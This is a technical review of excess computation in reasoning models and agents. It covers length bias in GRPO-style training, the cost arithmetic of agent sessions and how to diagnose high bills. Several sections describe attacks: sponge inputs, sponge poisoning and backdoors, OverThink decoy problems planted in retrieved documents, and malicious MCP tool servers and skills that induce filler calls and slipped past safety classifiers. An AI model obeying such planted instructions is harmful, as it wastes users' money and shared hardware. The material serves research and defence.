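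Some of the long answers restated the question, some hedged, and others listed several candidates. When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny costumes. Another model, asked for the size of a dataset, replied that it was very large instead of giving the number of items, which was 3,029.

Long answers were less accurate, by almost 28 points on a set of questions about research papers. The scoring should have favoured them, because it gave credit for containing the right words and took nothing off for extra ones. Long answers also showed more uncertainty on all five sets of questions. The researchers measured uncertainty in open models by the probability the model assigned to its own words, and in closed models by how much repeated answers disagreed.

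Newer reasoning models still tend to produce longer traces when their answers are wrong. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.3 and 4.8 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. The lengths overlapped heavily, so a long trace is only weak evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

The link between output length and correctness also appears in models without reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well length alone separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH-500, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Models with reasoning training averaged 0.872 and models without it averaged 0.878. The researchers had predicted a stronger link in the reasoning models, and they recorded the prediction as a failure. Length was a much poorer guide when they carried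 it over from one benchmark to another.

Much of this could reflect difficulty, since hard questions produce both long answers and mistakes. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the three-token questions, where a harder question doesn't need a longer answer. Preference training might add to the problem. Fein and colleagues found that reward models picked the correct answer 22.6% less often when it opened with an admission of doubt. Such rewards discourage admitting uncertainty, so a model trained on them might add detail or list several possible answers instead. The experiment tested only reward models, so it can't show whether trained models do this.

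### Rewarding only the final answer

When a program rather than a judge checks the answer, the reward does not favour long answers as such. Zhai and colleagues argue that this kind of reward still leads to overthinking, and they support the claim with a theorem about a simple model of reasoning.

In their model, solving a problem takes K successful moves. At each step the reasoner can choose one of three actions:

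- ADVANCE tries to make progress, and succeeds with probability p.
- IDLE produces text that makes no progress, such as rewording the problem or checking earlier work.
- STOP ends the trace and gives the answer.

The reward is 1 if the reasoner has made at least K successful moves when it stops, and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for extra steps. The theorem states that no policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a finite expected length is optimal. Zhai and colleagues conclude that such rewards make overthinking "the unique optimal behaviour", whatever the training algorithm or data.

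As stated, the theorem is false. A policy that keeps advancing until it has K successes and then stops always earns the reward, so no policy can do better. It needs K/p attempts on average, which is six when K = 3 and p = 0.5.

The full proof, in an appendix, contains the same counterexample. It takes any policy of finite expected length and improves it. Whenever the original would stop too early, the improved policy continues advancing "until n_A ≥ K is reached", where n_A is the number of successes. This adds at most K/p attempts on average, so the improved policy also has a finite expected length. It is also certain to succeed, but under the theorem no policy can have both properties.

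The error is in the other half of the proof, which is meant to show that the original policy must sometimes fail. Given that the policy made M attempts, the proof treats their outcomes as M independent coin tosses, all of which might have failed. That is valid only if the decision to stop did not depend on the successes. A policy that stops at its third success has exactly three successes whenever it stops, so its attempts cannot all have failed.

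The argument can be repaired by assuming that the reasoner can't tell whether an attempt has worked. It then has to settle on a number of attempts without knowing how they are going. With K = 3 and p = 0.5:

| Attempts | Chance of at least 3 successes | Gain from one more attempt (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12.5% | 18.75 |
| 6 | 65.6% | 11.7 |
| 12 | 98.1% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 99.98% | 0.009 |

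Another attempt always helps a little and carries no penalty, so the reasoner would always do better by making more attempts. By the formula, the best policy is never to stop, although in practice a reasoner that followed it would never give an answer. If each attempt reduced the reward by one percentage point, the best policy would be to stop after 12.

Real models fall somewhere in between. An agent that can run thorough tests on its code can detect fairly reliably when it has finished, while a model doing competition maths without a checker often can't. If the repaired argument is right, training on final answers alone should produce more surplus attempts on tasks where success is hard to check. Zhai and colleagues tested only maths, so their measurements can't show whether this is true.

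### Extra attempts and idle text

The corrected argument explains extra attempts better than it explains idle text. A policy that makes three successful moves, idles for a thousand steps and then stops earns the same reward as one that stops right after the third move, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages idling. A cap on trace length would discourage it slightly, because each idle step leaves less room for another attempt.

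Zhai and colleagues classify verification as idle, but a model that isn't told when its answer is correct needs some way to check whether it has finished. Verification that sometimes catches a mistake raises the expected reward, so training can encourage it. DeepSeek-R1 kept rederiving the domain of log x² after its first step had settled the question, and this repeated checking may be useful on harder problems.

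Training may not lengthen a model's reasoning even where longer reasoning would earn slightly more reward. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt is right. In groups of sixteen attempts, a model that succeeds 98.1% of the time gets every attempt right in about 73% of groups, and one that succeeds 99.98% of the time does so in 99.7%. At the higher success rate, very little training signal is left to favour longer reasoning.

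Zhai and colleagues point out that all four models they measured learned, directly or by imitation, from rewards that ignored length. This is consistent with their explanation, but they had no comparison model whose reward penalized length. Copying R1's long traces is enough to explain why R1-Distill-7B's traces are long, without the theorem.

Some of the checking and backtracking may come from before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Before any reinforcement learning, it already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, though not always with better accuracy.

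### How the algorithm weights long and short answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues found another possible cause in the GRPO formula. An attempt's advantage is its score relative to its group's average, and the algorithm divides this by the number of tokens in the attempt:

push on each token = advantage / length

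Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 200 tokens while the other has 5,000. If training divides the advantage by the answer's length, it pushes down each token of the short answer by 0.005 and each token of the long one by 0.0002. The penalty per token is 25 times smaller for the long answer, so training favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, it favours shorter ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger upward push.

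Liu and colleagues checked popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found the same division in all of them, although the PPO formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where averaging over tokens is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, doesn't divide by response length. With it, wrong answers stopped getting longer as training went on, and the model reasoned about as well as it did with GRPO. Dr. GRPO also drops a second adjustment, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by length.

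*RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently derived the same bias and found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while correct ones stayed at 212. This increase is only 5% and was measured on 100 easy problems, so it may be mostly noise.

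*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions lengthen a model's answers through this bias, because the model gets them wrong more often. But counting wrong answers overstates the effect, because the advantages within a group of attempts add up to zero. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one is 0.75 above the average reward and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, for a total of 3 on each side. The pull towards short correct answers therefore offsets at least some of the pull towards long wrong ones.

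A separate team agrees in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) that the bias matters little in GRPO for this reason. They found that it matters much more in GSPO, a successor that makes training more stable for some large models, and that it shortens answers there. Both algorithms discard updates that would change the model too much, but GSPO discards whole answers instead of single tokens. With common settings, it discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the remaining updates come mostly from correct answers, where dividing by length favours brevity. When the team trained the same model with each algorithm, keeping everything else the same, the model's answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

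Their fix multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. Answers then grew longer during training, and accuracy on a hard maths competition was up to 6.9% higher than with GSPO. In this case, the bias had been cutting reasoning that the model needed.

The training questions also affected answer length. Under GSPO, a model's answers got shorter when it trained on a mix of science and chart questions, and longer when the team added harder maths problems. The team's reward gave one point for a correct answer and half a point for the required format, and subtracted points for length only when an answer came close to the limit. Under a reward that mostly ignores length, answers can evidently get longer or shorter depending on whether longer reasoning helps with the training questions.

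Dividing by length favours brevity in correct answers, so it can't directly explain their surplus reasoning, though it may contribute indirectly. A model writes its reasoning before the answer is graded, so surplus reasoning that training fails to discourage in wrong answers can also appear in correct ones.

A developer who sees answers lengthening during training should therefore record the lengths of right and wrong attempts separately. If only the wrong ones are growing, the division by length is a likely cause. The comparison has to use the same questions throughout, preferably ones that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others at every stage. As a model improves, its wrong answers come increasingly from hard questions, which take longer to attempt, so the average wrong answer would grow even under an algorithm with no length bias.

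## Inputs and poisoned training that inflate consumption

Outsiders can also make a model use more computation than a task needs. They might send it a hostile input, plant text where the model will read it, operate a tool that an agent relies on, or tamper with the model's training. The user or provider pays for the extra computation, and the answer is often still correct.

In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish what makes a computation resource-intensive from how an attacker triggers it. For example, a hostile prompt and tampered weights can both keep a model from ending its answer, so a defense against one may not stop the other.

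### Sponge examples

A sponge example is an input built to make a model use as much energy or time, or produce as much output, as possible. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea and described two reasons why inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of energy and time to process.

One attack exploits the way some chips handle zeros. A neural network multiplies huge quantities of numbers, and many of its activations, the values it computes along the way, are zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros uses more energy. The attack can at most undo this saving, and it has little effect on ordinary graphics chips, which generally don't skip individual zeros.

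The other reason is the length of the input and output. A translation model writes one token at a time until it produces an end marker, and each step depends on all the tokens so far. An input that splits into many tokens and leads to a long translation therefore adds steps and increases the compute each step needs. With a common English vocabulary, the word "athazagoraphobia" splits into four tokens, or seven if one letter is wrong.

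To find inputs that raise consumption, the researchers started with random ones, measured the energy or time each took, kept the tenth that took the most, and mixed and altered those to make the next batch. With 15-character inputs, the energy one English-to-German model used rose from 28 to 875 joules, a factor of 31. For an English-to-French model, it rose only about fourfold. With 50-character inputs, consumption roughly doubled on two tasks where the model only labels a text, but it rose 27-fold on a third such task, so longer output can't be the whole explanation.

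Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translator, knowing nothing about its internals and measuring only its response time. Ordinary text took about 1 ms, while the worst 50-character input took about 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. Some translations ran to thousands of characters. The researchers suspected that Azure was caching translations. If some of the ordinary text came from the cache, the 1 ms baseline is too low and the 6,000-fold ratio is too high.

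### A much smaller effect on image classifiers

The same researchers raised energy use by only 1–3% on image classifiers. These models take a picture of fixed size and return a label, so an attacker can't lengthen the output and can only reduce the number of zeros. In *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) re-ran several attacks on two image classifiers and also found increases of at most about 3%. One of the original methods sometimes produced images that took up to 5% less energy to process than ordinary ones.

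The thirty-fold increase was for language models, so these results don't contradict it. The original image results have also held up fairly well. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) rebuilt both of the 2020 methods and got shares of non-zero activations that were, on average, within about four percentage points of the published figures.

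Müller and Quiring also explain why the images have this effect. Most sponge images are close to plain colour. In a flat patch, the outputs of a filter that responds to edges or textures cluster tightly around zero. The next layer shifts them slightly, more often up than down, and this can move the whole cluster above zero, leaving hardly any negative values for the network to set to zero. In one classifier, ResNet-18, 59% of these activations were non-zero for ordinary photographs and 71% for nearly plain images.

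This attack can raise energy use only slightly. In Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' tests, skipping zeros cut ResNet-18's energy use to 86.6% of what it would otherwise have been, so removing the whole saving would raise consumption by about 15% (1/0.866 ≈ 1.15).

### Poisoning the model during training

A sponge example raises the cost of a single input, so the attacker has to keep making new ones. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack into training, so that the finished model uses more energy on every ordinary input. In their main scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model and checks only that the result is accurate enough. The attacker changes the quantity that training minimises to

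error on all training examples − s × activity on a few of them

The attacker trains the model to minimize its error minus s times its activity, where activity is roughly the number of non-zero activations and s is a weight the attacker chooses. Minimizing the error keeps the model accurate, while subtracting activity makes training increase it. The attacker needs to control only a few of the training updates, and can lower s to keep the model's energy use under a limit set by the customer.

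Cinà and colleagues found that the attack could cancel almost all the savings from chips that skip zeros. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues measured a much smaller effect, with energy rising by 0.6% to 2.4% across two models and two image datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points in one case and by 0.2 points or less in the other three. The teams may have weighted the activity term differently.

Even if the effect is small, sponge poisoning matters because the model itself has learned to consume more. A customer can use clean inputs and trusted software and still pay more, and an accuracy test won't reveal why. Training directly rewarded the extra activity, but this isn't evidence of resource-seeking, because the classifier still only labels pictures and acquires nothing.

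Attackers can also add a backdoor, which raises consumption when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image. Consumption on other inputs is meant to stay normal, but it doesn't always. In one test by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, a backdoored model used 3.1% more energy than the untampered model on images with the trigger and 2.0% more on clean ones. It was also 12 percentage points less accurate on the images with the trigger.

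Poisoning could cost far more in a language model, whose output can keep growing until it reaches a limit. Zhang and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind, BadReasoner and BadThink, in which a trigger makes a reasoning model think for longer than it needs to. (Their survey also credits sponge poisoning with lengthening language-model output, but Cinà and colleagues' attack was on image classifiers.)

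Zhao and colleagues, who were studying length bias rather than attacks, found that changing only the labels on a model's training pairs made its answers much longer. This suggests that an attacker might not need to change much. An attacker who chose the labels deliberately might achieve a larger effect.

### Decoy problems for reasoning models

Most outsiders can't alter a commercial model's training, but they may control some of its input. Engorgio, an early attack on language models, used prompts designed to keep a model from ending its answer. As Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attack requires access to the model's weights and tends to produce off-task text, so a user would probably notice it.

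OverThink, a 2025 attack, is harder to spot. The attacker, who doesn't need access to the model's weights, puts an unrelated problem in a document the model is likely to retrieve. The model works on this decoy in its reasoning trace, then answers the user's question. If the provider hides the trace, the user sees only a normal answer that took longer and cost more.

Zhou and colleagues re-ran OverThink on six models. Their tasks didn't involve retrieved documents, so they put the decoy in the user's question. Average output grew to between 1.5 and 34 times its normal length, depending on the model and benchmark. The attack sometimes made the answer wrong. GLM-4.5-Air normally solved 95% of the tasks in one benchmark, but under attack it produced both the extra reasoning and a correct answer on only 57.5%. Automated monitors that could read the whole exchange often flagged these runs.

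### Tool servers that prolong the work

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing tools and exchanging requests and results. In Zhou and colleagues' attack, the attacker runs an MCP tool server but can't see inside the model or change the harness or the user's request. The attack starts only when the agent chooses the attacker's tool for a legitimate task.

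The malicious server eventually returns the correct result. Before that, its messages present a series of extra calls as part of the normal procedure, and the model has to write a long block of filler for each one. The researchers used an automated search to refine the wording. They tested the attack in a simulator, on 464 requests that each needed one tool. These are the results on BFCL, one of their two benchmarks:

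| Model | Output tokens, honest server | Output tokens, malicious server | Increase | Tasks solved, honest server | Attack worked and task solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395× | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88× | 98.5% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174× | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |
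| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436× | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95× | 98.0% | 92.4% |

The 658-fold increase mostly reflects how few tokens Mistral Large normally used. Under attack, it wrote fewer tokens than any of the other models. Seed-32B wrote the most, but its increase was only 95-fold because it normally wrote 950. The range of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per request is more useful for estimating the damage. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, Mistral's 57,255 tokens would cost $2.29, compared with about a third of a cent for its usual 87.

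The attack can also affect other users of the same hardware. While a model runs, it keeps a record of the text so far in the chip's memory. At its peak, this record usually took up less than 1% of the available space with an honest server, but 35–74% with a malicious one. An ordinary task running on the same machine slowed to about half its normal speed.

Monitors that looked for suspicious content rarely detected the attack. The researchers asked the models to check their own behaviour and gave two safety classifiers the full record of each run, but each of these checks flagged fewer than 3% of the runs. A filter for unusual text didn't help either, because the server's messages read like ordinary tool documentation. Counting tokens would still reveal the attack, since a lookup that normally takes 87 tokens would take 57,000.

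### Why capping each response is not enough

Zhou and colleagues limited each response to 16,384 tokens. This limit contains OverThink fairly well because all of the extra reasoning happens in one response. A malicious tool server gets around it by causing more responses, each with its own 16,384-token limit. Six calls at the limit would total 98,304 tokens, more than any model averaged under attack.

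The model may also have to read the filler again. Suppose it writes L tokens of filler in each of n calls and the harness keeps all of them. The model then reads L tokens after the first call, 2L after the second, and so on, for a total of

L × n(n + 1) / 2

With 10,000 tokens of filler in each of six calls, the model writes 60,000 tokens and reads 210,000. With twelve calls, it writes 120,000 and reads 780,000. Caching lowers the price of the repeated tokens but does not remove them.

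A limit on the whole session restricts total consumption, but it may not stop the attack. When Zhou and colleagues capped total tokens or tool calls, the attack adapted and used as much of the allowance as possible.

### A malicious skill in a working agent

*Clawdrain* tests a similar attack outside a simulator. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can extend with skills, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes code. The attacker publishes a malicious skill and waits for someone to install it. The skill then makes the agent complete several rounds of supposed verification before delivering the result.

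The researchers ran the attack at three strengths on their own accounts. The table compares an ordinary request with the strongest attack, using list prices from July 2026.

| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens, under attack | Output tokens, under attack | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 (16.4×) | 1,273 | $0.019 → $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 (2.9×) | 3,667 | $0.008 → $0.023 |
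| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 (5.1×) | 5,333 | $0.187 → $1.011 |

Input grew by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4 across all three strengths. The dollar figures are upper bounds because they don't include the discount for cached input, which was most of the input.

Output grew at most 16-fold, far less than in the simulator. One reason is that the models used scripts to generate the filler. DeepSeek wrote one early on, and Gemini did so after writing some of the filler itself. Demanding more calls and forty times as much filler per call raised DeepSeek's input only from 149,523 to 154,844 tokens. Even with scripts, the extra rounds still used tokens, because the agent rereads its instructions, installed skills and history in each one.

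The attack didn't always preserve the answer. At the highest attack strength, Claude used about five times as many input tokens as usual and still failed to return the expected result. A test that counted only successful attacks would have missed this extra token use.

How much a user can see depends on the interface. A chat window may show every repeated call, while a terminal may show only a short progress message and a scheduled job may show nothing until someone reads the logs. In one successful Gemini run, the attack added nine model calls, six tool calls and 56 seconds. Dong and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice, and they left defences to future work.

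### Defences against particular attacks

Shumailov and colleagues suggested measuring the time or energy that ordinary inputs take before deployment, then cutting off any request that goes well beyond it. This would work best where ordinary requests use similar amounts of time and energy. For a reasoning model, a low cutoff would also stop legitimate work on hard questions. If the measurements come from a poisoned model, its inflated consumption will look normal. Limiting the number of requests isn't enough, because each sponge example uses more time or energy than an ordinary request.

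A defender could look for attacks on zero-skipping chips by monitoring the share of activations that are non-zero. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' figures suggest this would be hard to do one image at a time. In an untampered ResNet-18, the share ranged from 54% to 64% on ordinary images and averaged 58.8%. One set of sponge images averaged 62.4%, which is within the normal range. A poisoned copy of the model averaged 60.4% on ordinary images, so someone with an untampered copy could detect the difference by averaging over many images. This kind of monitoring wouldn't catch attacks that make a language model write more tokens.

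Sanitisation tries to repair the model itself. Cinà and colleagues trained poisoned models further with the attacker's objective reversed, so that the training reduced their activity. This lowered the models' energy use, but the researchers warn that sanitisation may be too expensive for most users. Customers who outsourced training because they couldn't afford it are especially unlikely to have the money for more.

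Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also describe earlier attempts to reduce the effect of sponge images by limiting activations, compressing the model or training it on hostile examples. None helped much without reducing accuracy. A defence also has to use less energy than the attack would waste, which is difficult when the attack raises energy use by only 3%.

With tool servers, Gu and colleagues point out that a cap can limit either how much work a costly step takes on or how much of its output gets through. The position of the cap matters because shortening a reply after the model has written it saves no computation, while refusing a seventh tool call prevents the work that would have followed. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's tool use with its normal pattern for the task, which addresses the weakness in content filters that their attack exploited.

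### Telling an attack from an ordinary habit

Suppose a file-lookup agent starts using 60,000 tokens on requests that used to take a few hundred. To find the cause, an investigator can change one thing at a time while keeping the effort setting and harness the same. Each version needs several runs because a model's token use can vary a lot on the same request.

The input is usually the easiest thing to change. The investigator can start a fresh session, restate the request in plain words and remove any retrieved documents. If consumption drops, putting the documents back one at a time should show which one is responsible. Some documents are just hard to work with, so the investigator still has to read that document and check whether the extra reasoning was about the user's question.

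The investigator can test the tools next by replacing the suspect server with a trusted one, or with a simple stand-in that returns the same final result immediately. If the long chain of calls disappears, the original server was causing it. With OpenClaw, the investigator should uninstall a suspect skill rather than just avoid using it, because the agent reads the instructions of every enabled skill on each call. This test doesn't show whether the extra calls are malicious, since a badly designed server could also require pointless confirmations. The server's messages and code may show whether the extra steps have a legitimate purpose.

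If the excess persists with clean inputs and trusted tools, the model itself is the most likely cause. With an open model, the investigator can download an untampered copy from the original developer and run both models on the same ordinary tasks. If the attack might target zero-skipping hardware, the comparison should also measure energy or activations, not only tokens. Customers of a closed model usually can't get an untampered copy. They can try an earlier version, but any difference might just be the result of a routine update.

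If the suspect copy consumes more than the untampered copy, something has changed the model, but ordinary fine-tuning can also teach it to write longer responses. To distinguish tampering from ordinary fine-tuning, the investigator needs the training data, the reward and a record of who could alter them. Normal consumption doesn't rule out a backdoor, because clean inputs may not contain the trigger. If the requests with high consumption share an unusual phrase or image, the investigator should run both copies with and without it. If there is a backdoor, adding the phrase or image would raise the suspect copy's consumption much more than the untampered copy's.

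## Finding where an agent's tokens go

Most of the tokens an agent is billed for are text the model has already read, because the harness sends it the whole history again at every turn. Late in a long session, a one-line command can use hundreds of thousands of input tokens.

### The arithmetic of repeated context

Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The total grows in the same way as the filler in the tool-server attack, so over n turns the model reads

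2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

The input totals 2.55 million tokens for 50 turns and 650,000 for 25, so halving the turns cuts it by about three quarters. The saving is smaller if the agent does the same work in fewer turns, for example by running two commands at a time. Each of the 25 turns then adds 4,000 tokens, and the total is 1.3 million, about half the original.

The table uses GPT-6 Astra's input prices, which are $10 per million fresh tokens and $1 per million cached tokens. The last column assumes that each turn's new text costs the full price once and the cached price on every later turn.

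| Session | Input tokens | Input cost, no caching | Input cost, with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 turns, 2,000 tokens each | 2,550,000 | $25.50 | $3.45 |
| 25 turns, 4,000 tokens each | 1,300,000 | $13.00 | $2.20 |
| 25 turns, 2,000 tokens each | 650,000 | $6.50 | $1.10 |

Caching cuts the cost of the 50-turn session by 86%, but the number of reread tokens still grows with the square of the number of turns. With caching, rereading makes up 71% of the cost at 50 turns and would make up 91% at 200.

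If the cache stops working, the 50-turn session costs seven times as much for the same number of tokens. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a problem of this kind earlier in 2026. In a post recorded by Codex Resets, an unofficial log, Codex lead Tibo Sottiaux traced fast-draining usage limits to an optimization that had affected how often the cache worked when Codex condensed the history of long sessions. Anyone investigating a bill should therefore count fresh input, cached input and output separately.

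### What 16,000 coding runs used

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Each model tried each task four times in the same harness, OpenHands. The models all date from 2025 and include GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.

On average, an agent's task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Most of the extra tokens were input. The study calls this growth exponential, but if each turn adds a similar amount to the context, total input grows with the square of the number of turns, which is much slower.

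In the researchers' breakdown of Claude Sonnet 4.5's costs, exploring the code took 30% of the turns, fixing it took 34%, and setup, testing and finishing up took the rest. Cached input was the largest cost in each phase, even though an output token costs dozens of times as much as a cached one. In one 31-turn run, the cost of rereading cached input rose gradually, and costs jumped when the agent added new content by opening files, running tests or writing a script.

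Those jumps, especially the early ones, are a good place to start looking for savings, because the model processes the added text again in every later turn.

### The same task at twice the price

When a model tried the same task four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. The widest gap was 30-fold, but in ordinary work the gap is likely to be about twofold. Even with a twofold gap, someone who compares set-ups using one run of each can easily mistake chance for a real difference.

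More expensive runs were not reliably more successful. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell among the runs that used the most tokens.

Because the comparison is between runs of the same task, differences in task difficulty can't explain the result, but bad luck within a run still could. An agent that misreads the problem early will probably use more tokens and be more likely to fail, even if the extra tokens do no harm. Developers also can't safely assume that every run with high token use should be stopped. If accuracy only levels off as token use rises, many of these runs still succeed, and a limit set near typical token use would stop them before they finish.

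The high-token runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Among the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions were repeats. An agent has more opportunities to return to a file in a longer run, so some of this increase would appear even if every visit were useful.

### Tool calls that were not needed

An agent usually doesn't need to reopen a file if the file hasn't changed and its text is still in the history. After an edit, reopening it may help the agent catch a mistake. An investigator who counts repeated views therefore still has to check what happened between them to tell which were unnecessary.

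Agents may also write tests that make little difference. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes a study of the tests agents write while working on SWE-bench tasks. Agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of the tests printed information instead of checking that the code was correct. When researchers prompted agents to write more or fewer tests, the share of tasks solved did not change significantly. Much of this testing may be unnecessary, although a small benefit could have gone undetected.

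A model may search the web for an answer it already knows. To check, a developer can ask the same questions with the search tool switched off and see how much accuracy drops. Each question should be asked several times, because a single correct answer could be a guess. The questions also have to resemble what users ask, which may include recent news that the model can't know from memory.

Searching may be worthwhile even if the model usually knows the answer. If it is right 98% of the time from memory and 99% of the time with a search, a hundred searches produce one more correct answer. With GPT-6 Astra, a search that returns 5,000 tokens costs six cents, including OpenAI's one-cent fee, so the extra correct answer costs $6. That is cheap for a question about drug doses but expensive for trivia. The cost is higher in a long session because the model keeps rereading the results.

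### Models that use more on every kind of task

Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. To test whether such differences arise because some models persist with hard tasks that others give up on, Bai and colleagues looked separately at 230 tasks that all eight models solved and 100 that none solved. The models' ranking by token use was much the same in both groups.

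The 230 solved tasks are the better evidence of excess, because models that used more tokens than GPT-5 only reached the same result. A particular model may still have needed its extra steps. Removing some of those steps and rerunning the tasks would show whether it did.

Models generally used more tokens on the tasks that none of them solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers suggest that models can't reliably recognize tasks they are unable to solve, so they keep exploring and retrying.

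Some of those tasks may have been impossible to pass as written. Bhati reports that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one leading model did not consistently solve, and found serious problems with the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. If a hidden test rejects correct solutions, the agent can't pass by working longer. The flawed task then partly causes the waste, though a model that gives up sooner will waste fewer tokens.

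Bai and colleagues describe token efficiency as an inherent characteristic of the model. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because every run used the OpenHands harness. A model trained to use a different set of tools might need fewer turns in a harness that provides them.

### Asking the agent for an estimate

If agents could predict their own token use, users could decide in advance whether a task was worth the price. The same study let each model explore the code and run commands, then asked it to estimate its token use instead of fixing the problem. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation in use between tasks.

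All eight models also tended to underestimate their token use, especially for input. This may be partly because earlier context is repeated as input on each turn. An agent that expects to take 25 turns but takes 50 will underestimate its output by a factor of about two and its input by a factor of about four. No advance estimate can predict how one run will differ from the next.

Estimating a task's cost can itself be expensive. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, while those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as doing it. The researchers think estimates could still help flag expensive tasks before they start.

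Human judgements of difficulty also predicted token use only weakly. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

### Separating the task, the model and the harness

A high bill can come from a task that needs a lot of work, a model that works wastefully, or a harness that makes the model take unnecessary turns. An investigator can separate these causes by changing the task, the model or the harness while keeping the other two fixed.

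| Suspected cause | Change | Keep the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | The codebase, programming language or wording of the request | Model and harness |
| Model | The model | Task and harness |
| Harness | The harness, or one of its settings | Task and model |

The investigator should record successes as well as tokens, because an agent that gives up early looks cheap.

Published comparisons of agents often change the model and the harness together. Dolezal (2026), in *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap*, compared two coding agents on the same 49 changes to a software project. The estimated cost was $44.00 for Claude Code running Opus 5.5 and $27.29 for Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol. The whole gap came from the larger changes, and Codex cost slightly more on the small and medium ones combined. Because both the model and the harness differed, the figures can't show which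 was responsible. They also count every attempt, whether or not it produced a usable change.

Running both models in both harnesses would help find the cause. If Opus used more tokens than Sol in each harness, the model would be the likely cause. If it did so only in Claude Code, the cause would be the combination, and ranking models or harnesses separately would not describe it properly.

### Changing only the task

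In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) kept the agent fixed and varied the code it worked on. They made six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair behaved the same from the outside, but one was tidier, with fewer problems flagged by an automatic code checker. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total.

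The agent succeeded equally often on both versions of the code. On the tidier version, it used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. Token use fell much less than return visits did, so those visits probably accounted for a modest share of the tokens. The repeated file views in Bai and colleagues' high-token runs may therefore not explain much of their token use.

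The researchers work for SonarSource, which makes the code checker, so they had an interest in finding that tidy code saves money. They also chose most of the tasks to pass through the parts of the code where the two versions differed most, which would tend to make the saving larger than on ordinary work. Before averaging, they dropped runs more than 50% away from the median, about a tenth of the total, so the result provides little evidence about whether messy code makes runaway sessions more likely.

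According to Bhati, researchers at Northeastern University found that token use also varied substantially between programming languages, even after they allowed for problem difficulty. Agents wrote code that didn't compile, treated the tests they were given as unreliable, and revised solutions that already passed. Revising a passing solution is similar to a reasoning model continuing after it has found the answer. Comparing languages doesn't completely isolate the task, because a model trained on less of a language will probably make more mistakes in it.

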